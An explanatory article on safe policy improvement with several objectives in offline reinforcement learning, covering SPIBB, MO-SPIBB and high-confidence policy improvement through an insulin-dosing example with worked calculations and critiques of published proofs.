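# Safe policy improvement over several objectives with high-probability guarantees

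## Baselines, several objectives and what the guarantee asks for

Safe policy improvement is the problem of replacing a decision rule in use with one learned from recorded data, while keeping the chance that the replacement is worse below a limit set in advance. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such a rule is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each action in each situation. The policy in use is the baseline policy, and the records usually come from its use. The problem arises where testing a new policy is expensive or dangerous, as in medicine, marketing or crop management. Most such decisions affect more than one outcome, and a policy that does better on one may do worse on another. The version with several objectives therefore requires the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on every one of them.

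A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal, and a formula called a bolus calculator sets the dose. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) uses this decision as a test case. The baseline is the treatment policy a physician has specified. One objective is to keep blood glucose close to its optimal level through the day. The other is to avoid low blood glucose, which can cause confusion, coma and death. These objectives conflict because a larger dose corrects high glucose but also makes low glucose more likely. If a program uses several months of the patient's records to propose new doses, someone has to decide whether the patient should switch.

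### The decision in mathematical form

The standard model for such a problem is a finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states X, a finite set of actions A, a starting state, and transition probabilities p(x′ | x, a), the chance of reaching state x′ after taking action a in state x. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A simplified version of the insulin case might have 50 states, each a combination of glucose reading and meal size, and five actions, each a possible dose.

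Each objective has its own reward signal, so d objectives give d signals. Here d is 2: the first signal is the deviation from optimal glucose, counted as a negative reward, and the second is a measure of low glucose, also negative. The return of a policy π on objective k is the expected discounted sum of that signal:

J_k(π) = E[ R_k,0 + γ R_k,1 + γ² R_k,2 + … ]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The action value q_k(x, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the patient takes dose a in state x and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage of that dose is its action value minus the average action value of the doses the policy would choose in that state. A dose can have a positive advantage for overall glucose control and a negative one for avoiding lows.

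The program does not know the transition probabilities. It has a dataset D of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and the rewards. From these it estimates a model by counting, in the way that Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, set out:

estimated p(x′ | x, a) = N(x, a, x′) / N(x, a)

N(x, a) is the number of times action a was taken in state x, and N(x, a, x′) is the number of times x′ came next. The estimated reward is the average of the recorded rewards. If the patient took the largest dose five times before a small meal and no low followed, the estimated risk of a low is zero. A program that searches for the best policy in this model will favor actions that look good because of lucky data like this. Simão and colleagues point out that even in very small problems, the rarest state-action pair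 almost always has a count of zero, and that ordinary planning on the estimated model can return policies that perform terribly in the real environment.

### The requirement for one objective and for several

For a single objective, safe policy improvement asks that

P( J(π) ≥ J(π_b) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

where π is the new policy, π_b the baseline, and both returns are the true ones. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend this to d objectives:

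P( for all k, J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ | D ) > 1 − δ

The failure probability δ is the largest accepted probability that the guarantee is false. With δ at 0.05, the user accepts up to a one in twenty chance that the new policy falls short on glucose control, on lows, or on both. The slack ζ is the shortfall the user will tolerate. Because of this slack, a policy can satisfy the requirement without improving on anything, as Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) note in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The same ζ applies to every objective, so their scales matter too. A slack of 2 may be trivial on a glucose score that runs to 1,000 but serious on a count of dangerous lows.

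The baseline always passes, because its difference from itself is zero. A program could therefore meet the requirement by returning the baseline unchanged, so it also needs an objective to maximize. Satija and colleagues ask for the policy with the largest weighted sum of returns, λ_1 J_1(π) + … + λ_d J_d(π), among those that pass, where the user sets the weights λ.

The requirement applies to average returns, so a policy that meets it may still leave the patient with a severe low on a particular day. It also compares the new policy only with the baseline, so if the physician's doses already cause too many lows, the new ones may cause just as many. Galesloot and colleagues' main criticism of the approach is that it assumes the baseline is safe and sets no minimum level of safety for the new policy.

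The guarantee also depends on where the words "for all k" appear. If they are inside the probability, the guarantee is joint, meaning that it covers all objectives at once. The general framework of Thomas and colleagues in 2019 puts them outside, so each constraint holds with its own probability, although a user can combine several conditions into one constraint to get a joint guarantee. With separate guarantees, the chances of failure can add up. If the chance is 5 percent for glucose control and 5 percent for lows, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10 percent. With ten objectives at 5 percent each, it can reach 50 percent.

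The usual fix is to divide the failure probability among the objectives, so that a total of 5 percent gives each of two objectives 2.5 percent. This widens the margins of error only modestly. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far the average of random samples is likely to stray from the true mean, the margin grows with the square root of ln(2/δ), where δ is the failure probability allowed for each objective. Going from 5 to 2.5 percent widens the margin by about 9 percent, and dividing the 5 percent among ten objectives widens each margin by about 27 percent.

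### Weighted sums and Pareto-optimal policies

Scalarisation means turning several objectives into one number, usually the weighted sum above. Satija and colleagues show that applying the guarantee only to this number fails because the sum can rise while one of the objectives gets worse. Suppose the weights are equal and the new doses raise the return for glucose control by 10 but lower the return for lows by 3. The sum rises by 7, so the policy passes even though the patient has more lows than before.

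Users who try to fix this with a heavier weight on lows have little basis for choosing it. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the 2019 paper, illustrates the difficulty with a simulated hiring problem. A program predicts the aptitude of job applicants, and a penalty with weight λ discourages it from overrating one group and underrating the other. The smallest weight that kept the average gap below 0.1, on aptitudes that mostly ran from −3 to 3, was a little under 5. At half that weight the gap was well above the target, and at double the weight the predictions were needlessly inaccurate. Finding the right value took 1,000 simulated training sets, which no ordinary user would have. A limit on the gap itself is easier to set because it is in units that the user understands. A large λ also doesn't protect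 against bad luck in a small dataset, where a solution can look harmless but do harm on new cases.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Doses that give the same glucose control with fewer episodes of low blood sugar dominate the physician's doses. When neither of two policies dominates the other, choosing either one means doing worse on at least one objective.

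A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The set of all such policies is the Pareto frontier. A later section describes a system that learns a Pareto frontier and picks policies from it to test.

Neither Pareto optimality nor safe improvement implies the other. A policy with excellent glucose control and frequent lows can be Pareto-optimal, if any change that reduces the lows would worsen control, yet it does worse than the baseline on lows, which can be fatal. Conversely, a small, well-supported change to the physician's doses can beat the baseline on both objectives and still be far from the frontier. With zero slack, the joint requirement is close to dominance over a single policy, the baseline. Satija and colleagues do not claim that their policies are optimal, and they doubt that anyone could support such a claim from a fixed dataset without unrealistic assumptions.

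Someone who knows the application has to judge which outcomes to guarantee and which to include only in the weighted sum. In the insulin case, Thomas and colleagues hold that no gain in another objective should justify more frequent lows. They also mention the total amount of insulin injected, since long-term high insulin has some ill effects. Because these effects are minor compared with the risks of lows, Thomas and colleagues would let the program trade insulin against glucose control. That seems right, and it suggests keeping the list of guaranteed objectives short, since each objective added to the joint requirement can only shrink the set of policies that pass.

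### What the probability refers to

A statement such as "with 95 percent probability the new doses are no worse" can mean two things, which support different conclusions.

In the Bayesian reading, the data are fixed and the environment, here how this patient's body responds to insulin, is uncertain. The analyst begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments, and updates it with the records to obtain a posterior. The probability in the requirement is the posterior probability that the new policy does at least as well as the baseline. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) start from this form in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, seeking the policy with the highest expected return under the posterior, provided that the posterior probability of a shortfall greater than ζ is at most δ. A user with such a guarantee can say that, given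 these records and this prior, the probability that these doses are worse is at most 5 percent. This guarantee applies to the specific policy chosen, and its reliability depends on the prior.

In the confidence reading the environment is fixed and the dataset is random. The patient's metabolism is one definite thing, but a different few months would have produced different meals and readings. Thomas and colleagues write the guarantee as

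Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where a is the algorithm, a(D) the policy it returns from data D, and g a measure of undesirable behaviour that is positive when the policy is unacceptable. If one collected a large number of complete datasets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 100δ percent of the runs would return an unacceptable policy. The user may say: this procedure goes wrong at most one time in twenty. The user may not say that these particular doses have a 95 percent chance of being safe, because in this reading they either are or are not.

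A run in which the algorithm changes nothing also counts as a success. If an algorithm proposes new doses in only one run out of ten, and half of those proposals are harmful, its overall failure rate is 5 percent. That satisfies a 95 percent guarantee, but a patient who receives a proposal has a 50 percent chance that it is harmful. The guarantee alone does not rule this out, though nothing suggests that real algorithms behave this badly.

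Thomas and colleagues object to requirements stated in terms of belief. Suppose a program checks many candidate policies and may return any that passes a safety check at 95 percent confidence. Each check can err, and the program may select a policy precisely because its check erred. The chance of returning an unsafe policy can then be as large as δ times the number of candidates, which reaches 100 percent with twenty candidates at 5 percent each. This objection is serious when "belief" means a confidence bound computed separately for each policy, but it has less force against a true posterior. If the posterior probability of a shortfall is below δ for whichever policy the program selects, then the failure rate is below δ on average over the environments the prior describes, however many candidates there were. The Bayesian approach does not guarantee this rate in every single environment,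 including one with a patient whose metabolism the prior treated as very unlikely.

In practice, the Bayesian and frequentist readings of the guarantee mix. Laroche and colleagues call their bounds Bayesian, but the error terms behind such bounds come from results like Hoeffding's inequality, which assume a fixed environment and random samples. These error terms hold for all states and actions at once, so searching through many policies does not increase the failure probability.

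Both readings also depend on the future resembling the past. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that the guarantees are only approximate if the real problem does not fit the assumed model exactly. For example, a patient's records become less representative if the patient takes up running or their insulin needs drift over the year.

### How the field developed

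Much later work adopted the setup of the 2015 paper, in which the user chooses a minimum acceptable return and a failure probability δ. The algorithm either returns a policy or reports "No Solution Found", and the probability that it returns a policy below the minimum is at most δ. It uses importance sampling to estimate how a new policy would have done, reweighting recorded outcomes by how likely the new policy was to produce them. To avoid testing many candidates on the same data, Thomas and colleagues use one part of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. The method handles only one objective, and it either accepts the whole new policy or rejects it.

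Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, found this too blunt. The records may include many ordinary breakfasts but few late dinners, in which case a sensible program would change the breakfast doses and leave the dinner doses alone. Their method looks for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the baseline across all environments that are plausible given the data.

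Petrik and colleagues compare both policies in the same environment, whereas the standard test compares the new policy's worst-case return with the baseline's best-case return. Suppose the baseline's return is between 60 and 80, depending on the patient's metabolism, and a new dosing policy is better by 3 in every case. The standard test compares 63 with 80 and rejects the new policy. It would even reject the baseline as a replacement for itself, because 60 is less than 80. Comparing the two policies under the same metabolism shows a guaranteed gain of 3.

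They also show that the best policy may have to be randomized. Suppose one change of dose gains 1 in the first of two plausible environments and nothing in the second, and another change does the reverse. Either change alone guarantees no gain, but choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an expected gain of one half. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. Their practical algorithm avoids this difficulty by assuming that the model has no error for the baseline's own actions.

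SPIBB (Laroche et al., 2019) also falls back on the baseline but avoids the computationally heavy search. The user sets a threshold N∧. If a state-action pair appears fewer than N∧ times in the data, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. The remaining probability in that state goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those recorded at least N∧ times. Suppose that before a large meal the baseline gives 4 units of insulin 50 percent of the time, 5 units 45 percent of the time and 6 units 5 percent of the time, and that the data contain 100 such meals. With a threshold of 20, the 6-unit dose has too few records and keeps its 5 percent. The other 95 percent goes entirely to either 4 or 5 units, whichever has the higher estimated value. A dose that the physician never prescribed keeps a probability of zero.

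The rule cannot remove a rare dose, even one that looks harmful. Laroche and colleagues therefore tried a variant that may lower the probability of a rare action but never raise it. The variant loses the formal guarantee, but in their experiments it was even safer than the original.

For the original rule they prove that the new policy falls short of the baseline by no more than ζ, with probability 1 − δ, where

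ζ = (4 V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ ) ) − (estimated gain over the baseline)

V_max is the largest possible absolute value of a return, and |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The first term allows for error in the model and shrinks as the threshold N∧ rises. The second is the new policy's gain in the estimated model. Here ζ is calculated after N∧ is chosen, whereas in the general requirement the user chooses ζ.

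With 50 states, five doses, γ at 0.95, δ at 0.05 and V_max at 1, reducing the error term to 0.1 requires a threshold N∧ of about 56 million records for each state-action pair, far more than one patient's meals could provide. In practice, users tune N∧, so the theorem supports the form of the rule much more than any particular guarantee about its results. The evidence that SPIBB is safe at realistic thresholds comes from experiments.

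SPIBB requires the baseline's action probabilities, but a physician who doses by judgement has never written them down. Simão and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when these probabilities are estimated from the records, though with a somewhat larger ζ and δ.

The Seldonian framework of 2019 lets users define undesirable behaviour. A Seldonian algorithm returns a solution only if it satisfies the user's constraints with high confidence, and otherwise reports that it found none. The earlier methods are special cases in which the only undesirable behaviour is a fall in the main objective. The framework also moves work from the user to the algorithm's designer, because the user has to say what counts as harm but need not know which policies cause it.

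Thomas and colleagues tried this on the insulin problem in 200 trials with a detailed simulator of human metabolism. A conventional algorithm, whose reward already penalised low blood glucose, often proposed doses that made lows more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did, and it could improve on the initial doses with one to five months of data. However, it relied on an approximate statistical test, so the stated failure probability was also approximate. Its constraint covered only lows, so it did not guarantee that overall glucose control would be maintained. Satija and colleagues later extended the guarantee to every objective and adapted both SPIBB and high-confidence policy improvement to provide it.

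## Multi-objective SPIBB, which limits change where data are scarce

Satija and colleagues call their main method multi-objective SPIBB, or MO-SPIBB. It maximizes the weighted sum of returns while a separate constraint keeps each objective at or near the baseline. Even if a patient put all the weight on glucose control, the constraint on lows would still apply. MO-SPIBB also replaces the fixed threshold N∧ of the original SPIBB with a gradual limit on change. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced this limit in Soft-SPIBB, a single-objective method that did better than the original in experiments.

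### Why the weighted sum cannot be the constraint

As the insulin example showed, a safety requirement on the weighted sum can pass a policy that does worse on one objective. It also sets no limit on the loss, as an inequality in an appendix by Satija and colleagues makes clear. Write ΔJ_k for the new policy's return on objective k minus the baseline's. With two objectives and no slack, the inequality is

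λ_1 ΔJ_1 + λ_2 ΔJ_2 ≥ 0

which is the same as ΔJ_2 ≥ −(λ_1 / λ_2) ΔJ_1. If J_1 is the return for glucose control and J_2 the return for avoiding lows, the permitted loss on lows grows in proportion to the gain in glucose control. With equal weights, a gain of 500 permits a loss of 500. If the user gives lows a weight of zero, the constraint ignores them altogether.

Because each objective has its own constraint, badly chosen weights λ can miss an improvement but cannot remove the protection. Satija and colleagues want this protection to let users experiment with weights in dangerous settings. Trying several sets of weights on the same data also does not increase the probability of failure, because the error bounds cover every policy that meets the constraints. A user could compute a policy for each of ten sets of weights, compare their estimated returns and adopt any one of them.

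### How the error function limits change

MO-SPIBB starts from the model that the program estimates by counting. Around this estimate, Satija and colleagues define a set of plausible models, Ξ. A model belongs to Ξ if, for every state x and action a,

Σ_x′ | p(x′ | x, a) − estimated p(x′ | x, a) | ≤ e(x, a)

| r_k(x, a) − estimated r_k(x, a) | ≤ e(x, a) · r_max for every objective k

where r_k is the average reward on objective k and r_max the largest possible absolute reward. The error function e(x, a) has to be large enough that the true environment belongs to Ξ with probability at least 1 − δ. For the transition probabilities, Hoeffding's inequality gives

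e_p(x, a) = √( (2 / N(x, a)) · ln( 2 |X| |A| 2^|X| / δ′ ) )

where δ′ is the part of δ set aside for errors in the transitions. With 50 states, five doses and δ′ at 0.05, a dose with 100 records in a given state has an error of 0.94, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 2. With 10,000 records the error is 0.094.

Adding objectives hardly changes these errors. All objectives share the same transition probabilities, so e_p does not depend on their number d. Only the reward estimates multiply, because each state-action pair now has d average rewards that could be wrong. Dividing the remaining failure probability δ″ among all |X||A|d averages gives

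e_r(x, a) = √( (2 / N(x, a)) · ln( 2 |X| |A| d / δ″ ) )

The number of objectives affects the reward error e_r only through the square root of a logarithm. In the insulin case with δ″ at 0.05, going from one objective to ten raises e_r by 12 percent, and going to a hundred raises it by 22 percent. This increase makes no practical difference, because the factor 2^|X| makes the transition error much larger than the reward error. Satija and colleagues use one error function for both, which requires setting the rewards' share of δ to δ″ = d δ′ / 2^|X|. With 50 states and ten objectives, δ″ is about one part in 10^14 of δ′.

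The program never constructs Ξ. As Galesloot and colleagues point out, SPIBB methods define such a set only to state their guarantee. Searching it for the policy with the best worst-case improvement is the problem that Petrik and colleagues proved NP-hard. MO-SPIBB instead restricts how far the new policy may move from the baseline in each state:

Σ_a e(x, a) | π(a | x) − π_b(a | x) | ≤ ε

Here ε limits the total change in action probabilities, with the size of each change multiplied by the action's error. This allows larger changes for well-recorded actions than for rare ones. An action with no records has an infinite error, so its probability cannot change at all.

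Nadjahi and colleagues show that the original SPIBB is a special case of this rule, with an infinite error for every action below the threshold and an error of ε/2 for the rest. The absolute changes in one state add up to at most 2, so the budget never restricts actions with an error of ε/2. The soft rule also allows small changes to rare actions. Simão and colleagues note that the soft rule's proven bound is looser than the original's, although it found better policies in experiments.

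An analyst who knows more about the environment can lower the errors without collecting new data. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, pool the records of state-action pairs that have the same transition probabilities. If the patient responds to a dose the same way after lunch and dinner, the records from each meal can count for both. Pooling, combined with discarding actions that no optimal policy would use, cut the data SPIBB needed by several orders of magnitude. They worked with a single objective and the original threshold, but the transition error in MO-SPIBB depends on the same counts, so pooling should help there too.

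### Why each objective needs an advantage constraint

The budget limits how wrong the estimated effect of a change can be. It does not stop the program from making a change whose estimated effect on some objective is plainly bad. With one objective this isn't a problem, because the baseline is itself among the permitted policies and the best permitted policy must do at least as well in the estimated model. With several objectives, that argument protects only the weighted sum. Satija and colleagues therefore add a constraint for every objective k in every state x:

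Σ_a π(a | x) Adv_k(x, a) ≥ 0

Adv_k(x, a) is the advantage of action a over the baseline on objective k, calculated in the estimated model. The left-hand side is the average advantage of the actions the new policy would choose.

The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002, explains why this is enough:

J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) = Σ_x d_π(x) Σ_a π(a | x) Adv_k(x, a)

where d_π(x) is the expected discounted number of visits to state x under the new policy. The number of visits is never negative, so if the average advantage is at least zero in every state, the return in that model cannot fall. This holds however often the new policy visits each state, which matters because new doses lead to new glucose readings.

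The constraint is stricter than the requirement it enforces. A large gain in one state cannot offset a small loss in another, even if the overall return would rise. The advantages are also calculated as if the patient goes back to the baseline after the current dose, so a smaller lunch dose that helps only in combination with a different dinner dose will fail the test. Nadjahi and colleagues, who studied the same condition for one objective, call it a strong constraint that leads to conservative solutions.

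### The linear program and a worked example

The program starts from the baseline and repeats two steps. It first calculates the action values of the current policy on each objective in the estimated model, and combines them with the user's weights into a single value q_λ(x, a). Then it solves the following problem in every state:

maximize Σ_a π(a | x) q_λ(x, a)

subject to

- Σ_a e(x, a) | π(a | x) − π_b(a | x) | ≤ ε
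- Σ_a π(a | x) Adv_k(x, a) ≥ 0 for every objective k
- π(a | x) ≥ 0 for every action, and the probabilities sum to 1

The algorithm stops when the policy no longer changes. Nadjahi and colleagues remove the budget's absolute values, which are not linear, by adding a variable z(a) for each action and requiring that π − π_b ≤ z, π_b − π ≤ z, and Σ_a e(x, a) z(a) ≤ ε. The problem is then linear, so a standard solver finds the exact optimum. A solution always exists, because the baseline satisfies every constraint. Each further objective adds one constraint per state and one more set of values to calculate.

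A made-up case with one state and three doses shows how the constraints interact. The user puts all the weight on glucose control, and ε is 0.1.

| Dose | Baseline probability | Error | Value for glucose control | Value for avoiding lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Large | 0.1 | 0.8 | 3 | −2 |

The baseline's average value is 0.6 for glucose control and 0.64 for avoiding lows.

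Suppose first that there is no constraint on lows. Moving probability from the small dose to the medium one uses 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 of the budget per unit moved and gains 1. Moving it to the large dose instead uses 0.9 and gains 3. Both moves gain the same amount per unit of budget, so a budget of 0.1 allows an improvement of 0.333 either way. The resulting policy is (0.267, 0.633, 0.1) if all the moved probability goes to the medium dose, and (0.489, 0.3, 0.211) if it all goes to the large one. The value for avoiding lows drops by 0.067 with the medium dose and by 0.333 with the large one.

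The constraint on lows rules out both policies. Each unit of probability that moves from the small dose to the medium one lowers the value for avoiding lows by 0.2. The program can make up for this by using the large dose less, since each unit that moves from the large dose to the small one raises that value by 3. For every 15 units added to the medium dose, the large dose therefore has to lose one unit and the small dose loses the other 14. If u is the increase for the medium dose, the cost is

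0.1 · (14u/15) + 0.2 · u + 0.8 · (u/15) = 0.347u

Setting this equal to 0.1 gives u = 0.288 and the policy (0.331, 0.588, 0.081). Its value for avoiding lows is 0.331 + 0.8 · 0.588 − 2 · 0.081, which equals the baseline's 0.64 apart from rounding. Its value for glucose control is 0.831, a gain of 0.231.

Duality, the standard check on a linear program, confirms that no permitted policy does better. It also shows that raising the budget ε by 0.01 would add about 0.023 to the gain. Protecting against lows reduces the improvement in glucose control by about 31 percent. It also reverses one of the changes, so the program now cuts the large dose even though that dose has the highest value for glucose control.

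A constraint on the weighted sum would not have given this protection. With equal weights, the best policy within the budget is (0.267, 0.633, 0.1). It would pass because it raises the sum by 0.267, even though its value for avoiding lows is 0.067 below the baseline.

### What the guarantee covers

Satija and colleagues state the guarantee as Proposition 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every state x and for every objective k,

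v_k^π(x) − v_k^π_b(x) ≥ −ε V_max / (1 − γ)

where v_k^π(x) is the expected discounted sum of rewards on objective k from state x onward under policy π. The slack ζ of the general requirement is thus ε V_max / (1 − γ), and the user controls it through ε.

The proof applies the performance difference lemma to the true environment. The true advantages are unknown, so it splits each into the estimated advantage and an estimation error. The advantage constraints ensure that the estimated part is never negative. The error in each action value is at most e(x, a) V_max, so the budget limits the resulting loss to ε V_max per visit. Discounted visits over all states sum to 1 / (1 − γ), which gives the bound of ε V_max / (1 − γ) on the total loss.

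If V_max in the example is 3, the errors could cause a loss of up to 0.3 per visit. That is more than the estimated gain of 0.231, so even glucose control could get slightly worse. The slack is far larger at the settings Satija and colleagues used in their grid-world experiment. The proposition uses the same V_max for every objective, but the proof treats each objective separately, so each could have its own maximum and therefore a slack suited to its scale.

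The same reasoning also gives a guaranteed minimum, which partly answers the criticism that safe policy improvement sets no absolute level of safety. The new policy's true return is at least the baseline's true return, plus the estimated gain, minus an error term. Suppose the baseline leads to five lows a month, the new policy would prevent two of them according to the model, and the error term is one. The program can guarantee at most four lows a month. If the user demands at most three, it must report that it found no solution. The baseline's true return is also uncertain, but this uncertainty is easy to bound because the records were collected while the baseline was in use.

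Satija and colleagues write the requirement as a posterior probability given the data, but their proof uses only Hoeffding's inequality, with no prior or posterior. Proposition 3.1 is therefore a confidence statement, as is the guarantee that Petrik and Russell (2019) give in *Beyond Confidence Regions* for sets based on Hoeffding's inequality.

### The flaw in Soft-SPIBB and whether MO-SPIBB shares it

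Nadjahi and colleagues gave two safety theorems for Soft-SPIBB, and MO-SPIBB builds on the one that requires the advantage condition. Soft-SPIBB does not impose this condition and is guaranteed to satisfy it only if it stops after one round of improvement. In that round it maximizes the baseline's action values, so the average advantage cannot be negative. In later rounds it maximizes the values of a newer policy, and the condition can fail.

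For the full algorithm, Nadjahi and colleagues relied on a theorem that replaces the advantage condition with an assumption about how errors grow from one step to the next. It requires a constant κ below 1/γ such that, for every state and action,

Σ_x′,a′ e_p(x′, a′) π_b(a′ | x′) p(x′ | x, a) ≤ κ e_p(x, a)

The expected error at the next step must be at most κ times the current error. When γ is 0.95, κ must be below 1.053.

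*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) shows that this assumption fails in a simple environment, where the only action in the starting state leads with equal probability to one of n final states. If n is 4 and the data contain 400 visits to the starting state, each final state has about 100 visits. Errors shrink with the square root of the count, so the error at the next step is twice the current one, far above the permitted factor of 1.053. In general the factor is at least √n, and an uneven split of the visits makes it larger. For any γ above about 0.707, two final states are enough to break the assumption.

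Scholl and colleagues also checked the assumption on the randomly generated environments that Nadjahi and colleagues used in their experiments. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and dataset for which it held at every state-action pair. They conclude that Soft-SPIBB is not provably safe, contrary to a claim that Simão and colleagues had repeated.

This result invalidates the proof but does not show that Soft-SPIBB does harm. The counterexample has only one action, so every policy is identical to the baseline and none can perform worse. Soft-SPIBB was among the safer methods in the experiments of Scholl and colleagues.

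Scholl and colleagues fix this by imposing the advantage condition in every round, so that the other theorem applies. They also found a second gap, in that theorem's proof. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in the baseline's action values, but the inequality applies to averages of independent observations. An action value calculated in the estimated model is instead the solution of a system of equations that combines the estimated transitions of many states, some with far fewer records than the state in question. They write that they know of no way to apply the inequality to such a value.

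They therefore estimate the baseline's action values directly from the records, by averaging the discounted sums of rewards that followed each state-action pair (a Monte Carlo estimate). Hoeffding's inequality applies to this average if the sums are independent. If a patient passed through the same state several times in one recorded sequence and every pass counted, the sums would overlap and would not be independent. The slack becomes ε G_max / (1 − γ), where G_max is the largest possible absolute value of a single discounted sum. G_max can exceed V_max, because V_max bounds only expected values.

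The repaired algorithm performed almost as well as Soft-SPIBB, both on average and in the worst 1 percent of trials. Scholl and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per algorithm on random environments and on a problem called Wet Chicken, in which a person in a boat tries to stay close to a waterfall without going over it. However, both algorithms worked best with δ = 1, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The best performer in the SPIBB family was another variant, which can lower the probability of a rare action without using any of the budget but has no proof of safety.

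MO-SPIBB does not rely on the failed assumption. Its linear program imposes the advantage condition in every state and every round, so Proposition 3.1 needs only the theorem that requires this condition. Satija and colleagues wrongly describe the condition as equivalent to an improvement in the estimated model; a policy can improve the return without meeting the condition in every state. This error is harmless because the linear program imposes the stricter condition. Their claim that all the theoretical results on Soft-SPIBB extend to several objectives is too broad, because those results include the theorem that depends on the failed assumption.

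The second gap remains because the advantages in the linear program come from the estimated model, and the appendix bounds the error in transitions and rewards but not in action values. For action values, it relies on the step that Scholl and colleagues could not justify. The published proof of Proposition 3.1 is therefore incomplete, though the proposition may well be true.

The Monte Carlo repair should carry over to several objectives. The program would estimate the baseline's action values separately for each reward signal and use them in the advantage constraints, which would still be linear. Covering all d objectives at once would again add only ln d inside the square root.

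A Bayesian repair would also fix the mismatch in the requirement. The analyst would draw many environments from the posterior, calculate the baseline's action values in each, and choose e(x, a) so that the errors in all of them stay within bounds with posterior probability 1 − δ. The rest of the proof would need no changes, since it uses the error function only through this bound. The result would be the posterior statement that Satija and colleagues set out to guarantee, though it would depend on the prior.

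## Multi-objective HCPI, which tests a candidate policy on held-out data

MO-SPIBB gets its guarantee from an estimated model and a limit on how far the new policy may move. Satija and colleagues also propose a method whose guarantee needs neither. Multi-objective high-confidence policy improvement, or MO-HCPI, extends the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues published in 2015 from one objective to d. It has four steps:

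1. Split the recorded trajectories into a training set and a held-out test set. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states, actions and rewards, such as a day of meals and doses. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth of them in the training set.
2. Use the training set to find a candidate policy.
3. On the test set, estimate the candidate's return on each objective and subtract a confidence term to get a lower bound.
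4. Adopt the candidate if every lower bound is at least as high as the baseline's return on that objective. Otherwise keep the baseline.

Any method can supply the candidate, since a bad one should fail the test. Satija and colleagues maximize the weighted sum in the estimated model under the advantage constraints of MO-SPIBB, but without its budget on change. Thomas and colleagues use the training set to predict the lower bound each policy will get in the test, and look for the policy with the highest estimated return among those they expect to pass. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the same split to language models, using the held-out data to test for harmful responses.

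### Importance sampling and the length of a trajectory

To estimate from the baseline's records how the candidate would have performed, MO-HCPI reweights each trajectory by importance sampling, as the 2015 algorithm does.

Suppose a trajectory consists of two meals. At lunch the patient took 5 units of insulin, a dose that the baseline chooses with probability 0.5 and the candidate with probability 0.8. At dinner the patient took 6 units, where the probabilities are 0.25 and 0.5. The importance weight is the product of the two ratios:

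(0.8 / 0.5) · (0.5 / 0.25) = 1.6 · 2 = 3.2

This trajectory is 3.2 times as likely under the candidate policy as under the policy that collected the data, so its returns are multiplied by 3.2. If its returns, on scales from 0 to 1, were 0.7 for glucose control and 0.9 for avoiding lows, the weighted returns are 2.24 and 2.88. The estimate for each objective is the average weighted return over the test set.

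The estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average over possible datasets. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities cancel because they are the same under both policies. The program therefore needs no model of the patient's metabolism. The method works even if the records leave out something important, such as exercise, as long as the baseline's doses did not depend on it. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, state the main condition, which is that the baseline must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. Thomas and colleagues note that if it does not, the estimate is too low, which is an error on the safe side.

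Importance sampling's weakness is its high variance. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, in which the baseline chooses by coin toss and the candidate always takes the first action. A trajectory of H steps matches the candidate with probability 1/2^H and then has a weight of 2^H. All other trajectories have a weight of zero, so the variance of the weight is 2^H − 1. With ten steps, or about three days of meals, only one trajectory in 1,024 has a nonzero weight on average, so a test set of 400 has a 68 percent chance of containing none. Yet those 400 trajectories contain about 2,000 records of each action, which is plenty to estimate a model by counting. Importance sampling can't pool these records because it treats every sequence of actions as a separate case.

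This growth is typical. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the basic estimator grows exponentially with the number of steps. In an example from *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the variance is 2.8 at 4 steps, 256 at 16 and 5.8 billion at 64. When the variance was instead estimated from 100,000 simulated trajectories, the estimate was lower at 64 steps than at 32, even though the true variance is higher. The trajectories responsible for most of the variance were too rare to appear in the sample, so an estimate from a test set can look precise when it is poor.

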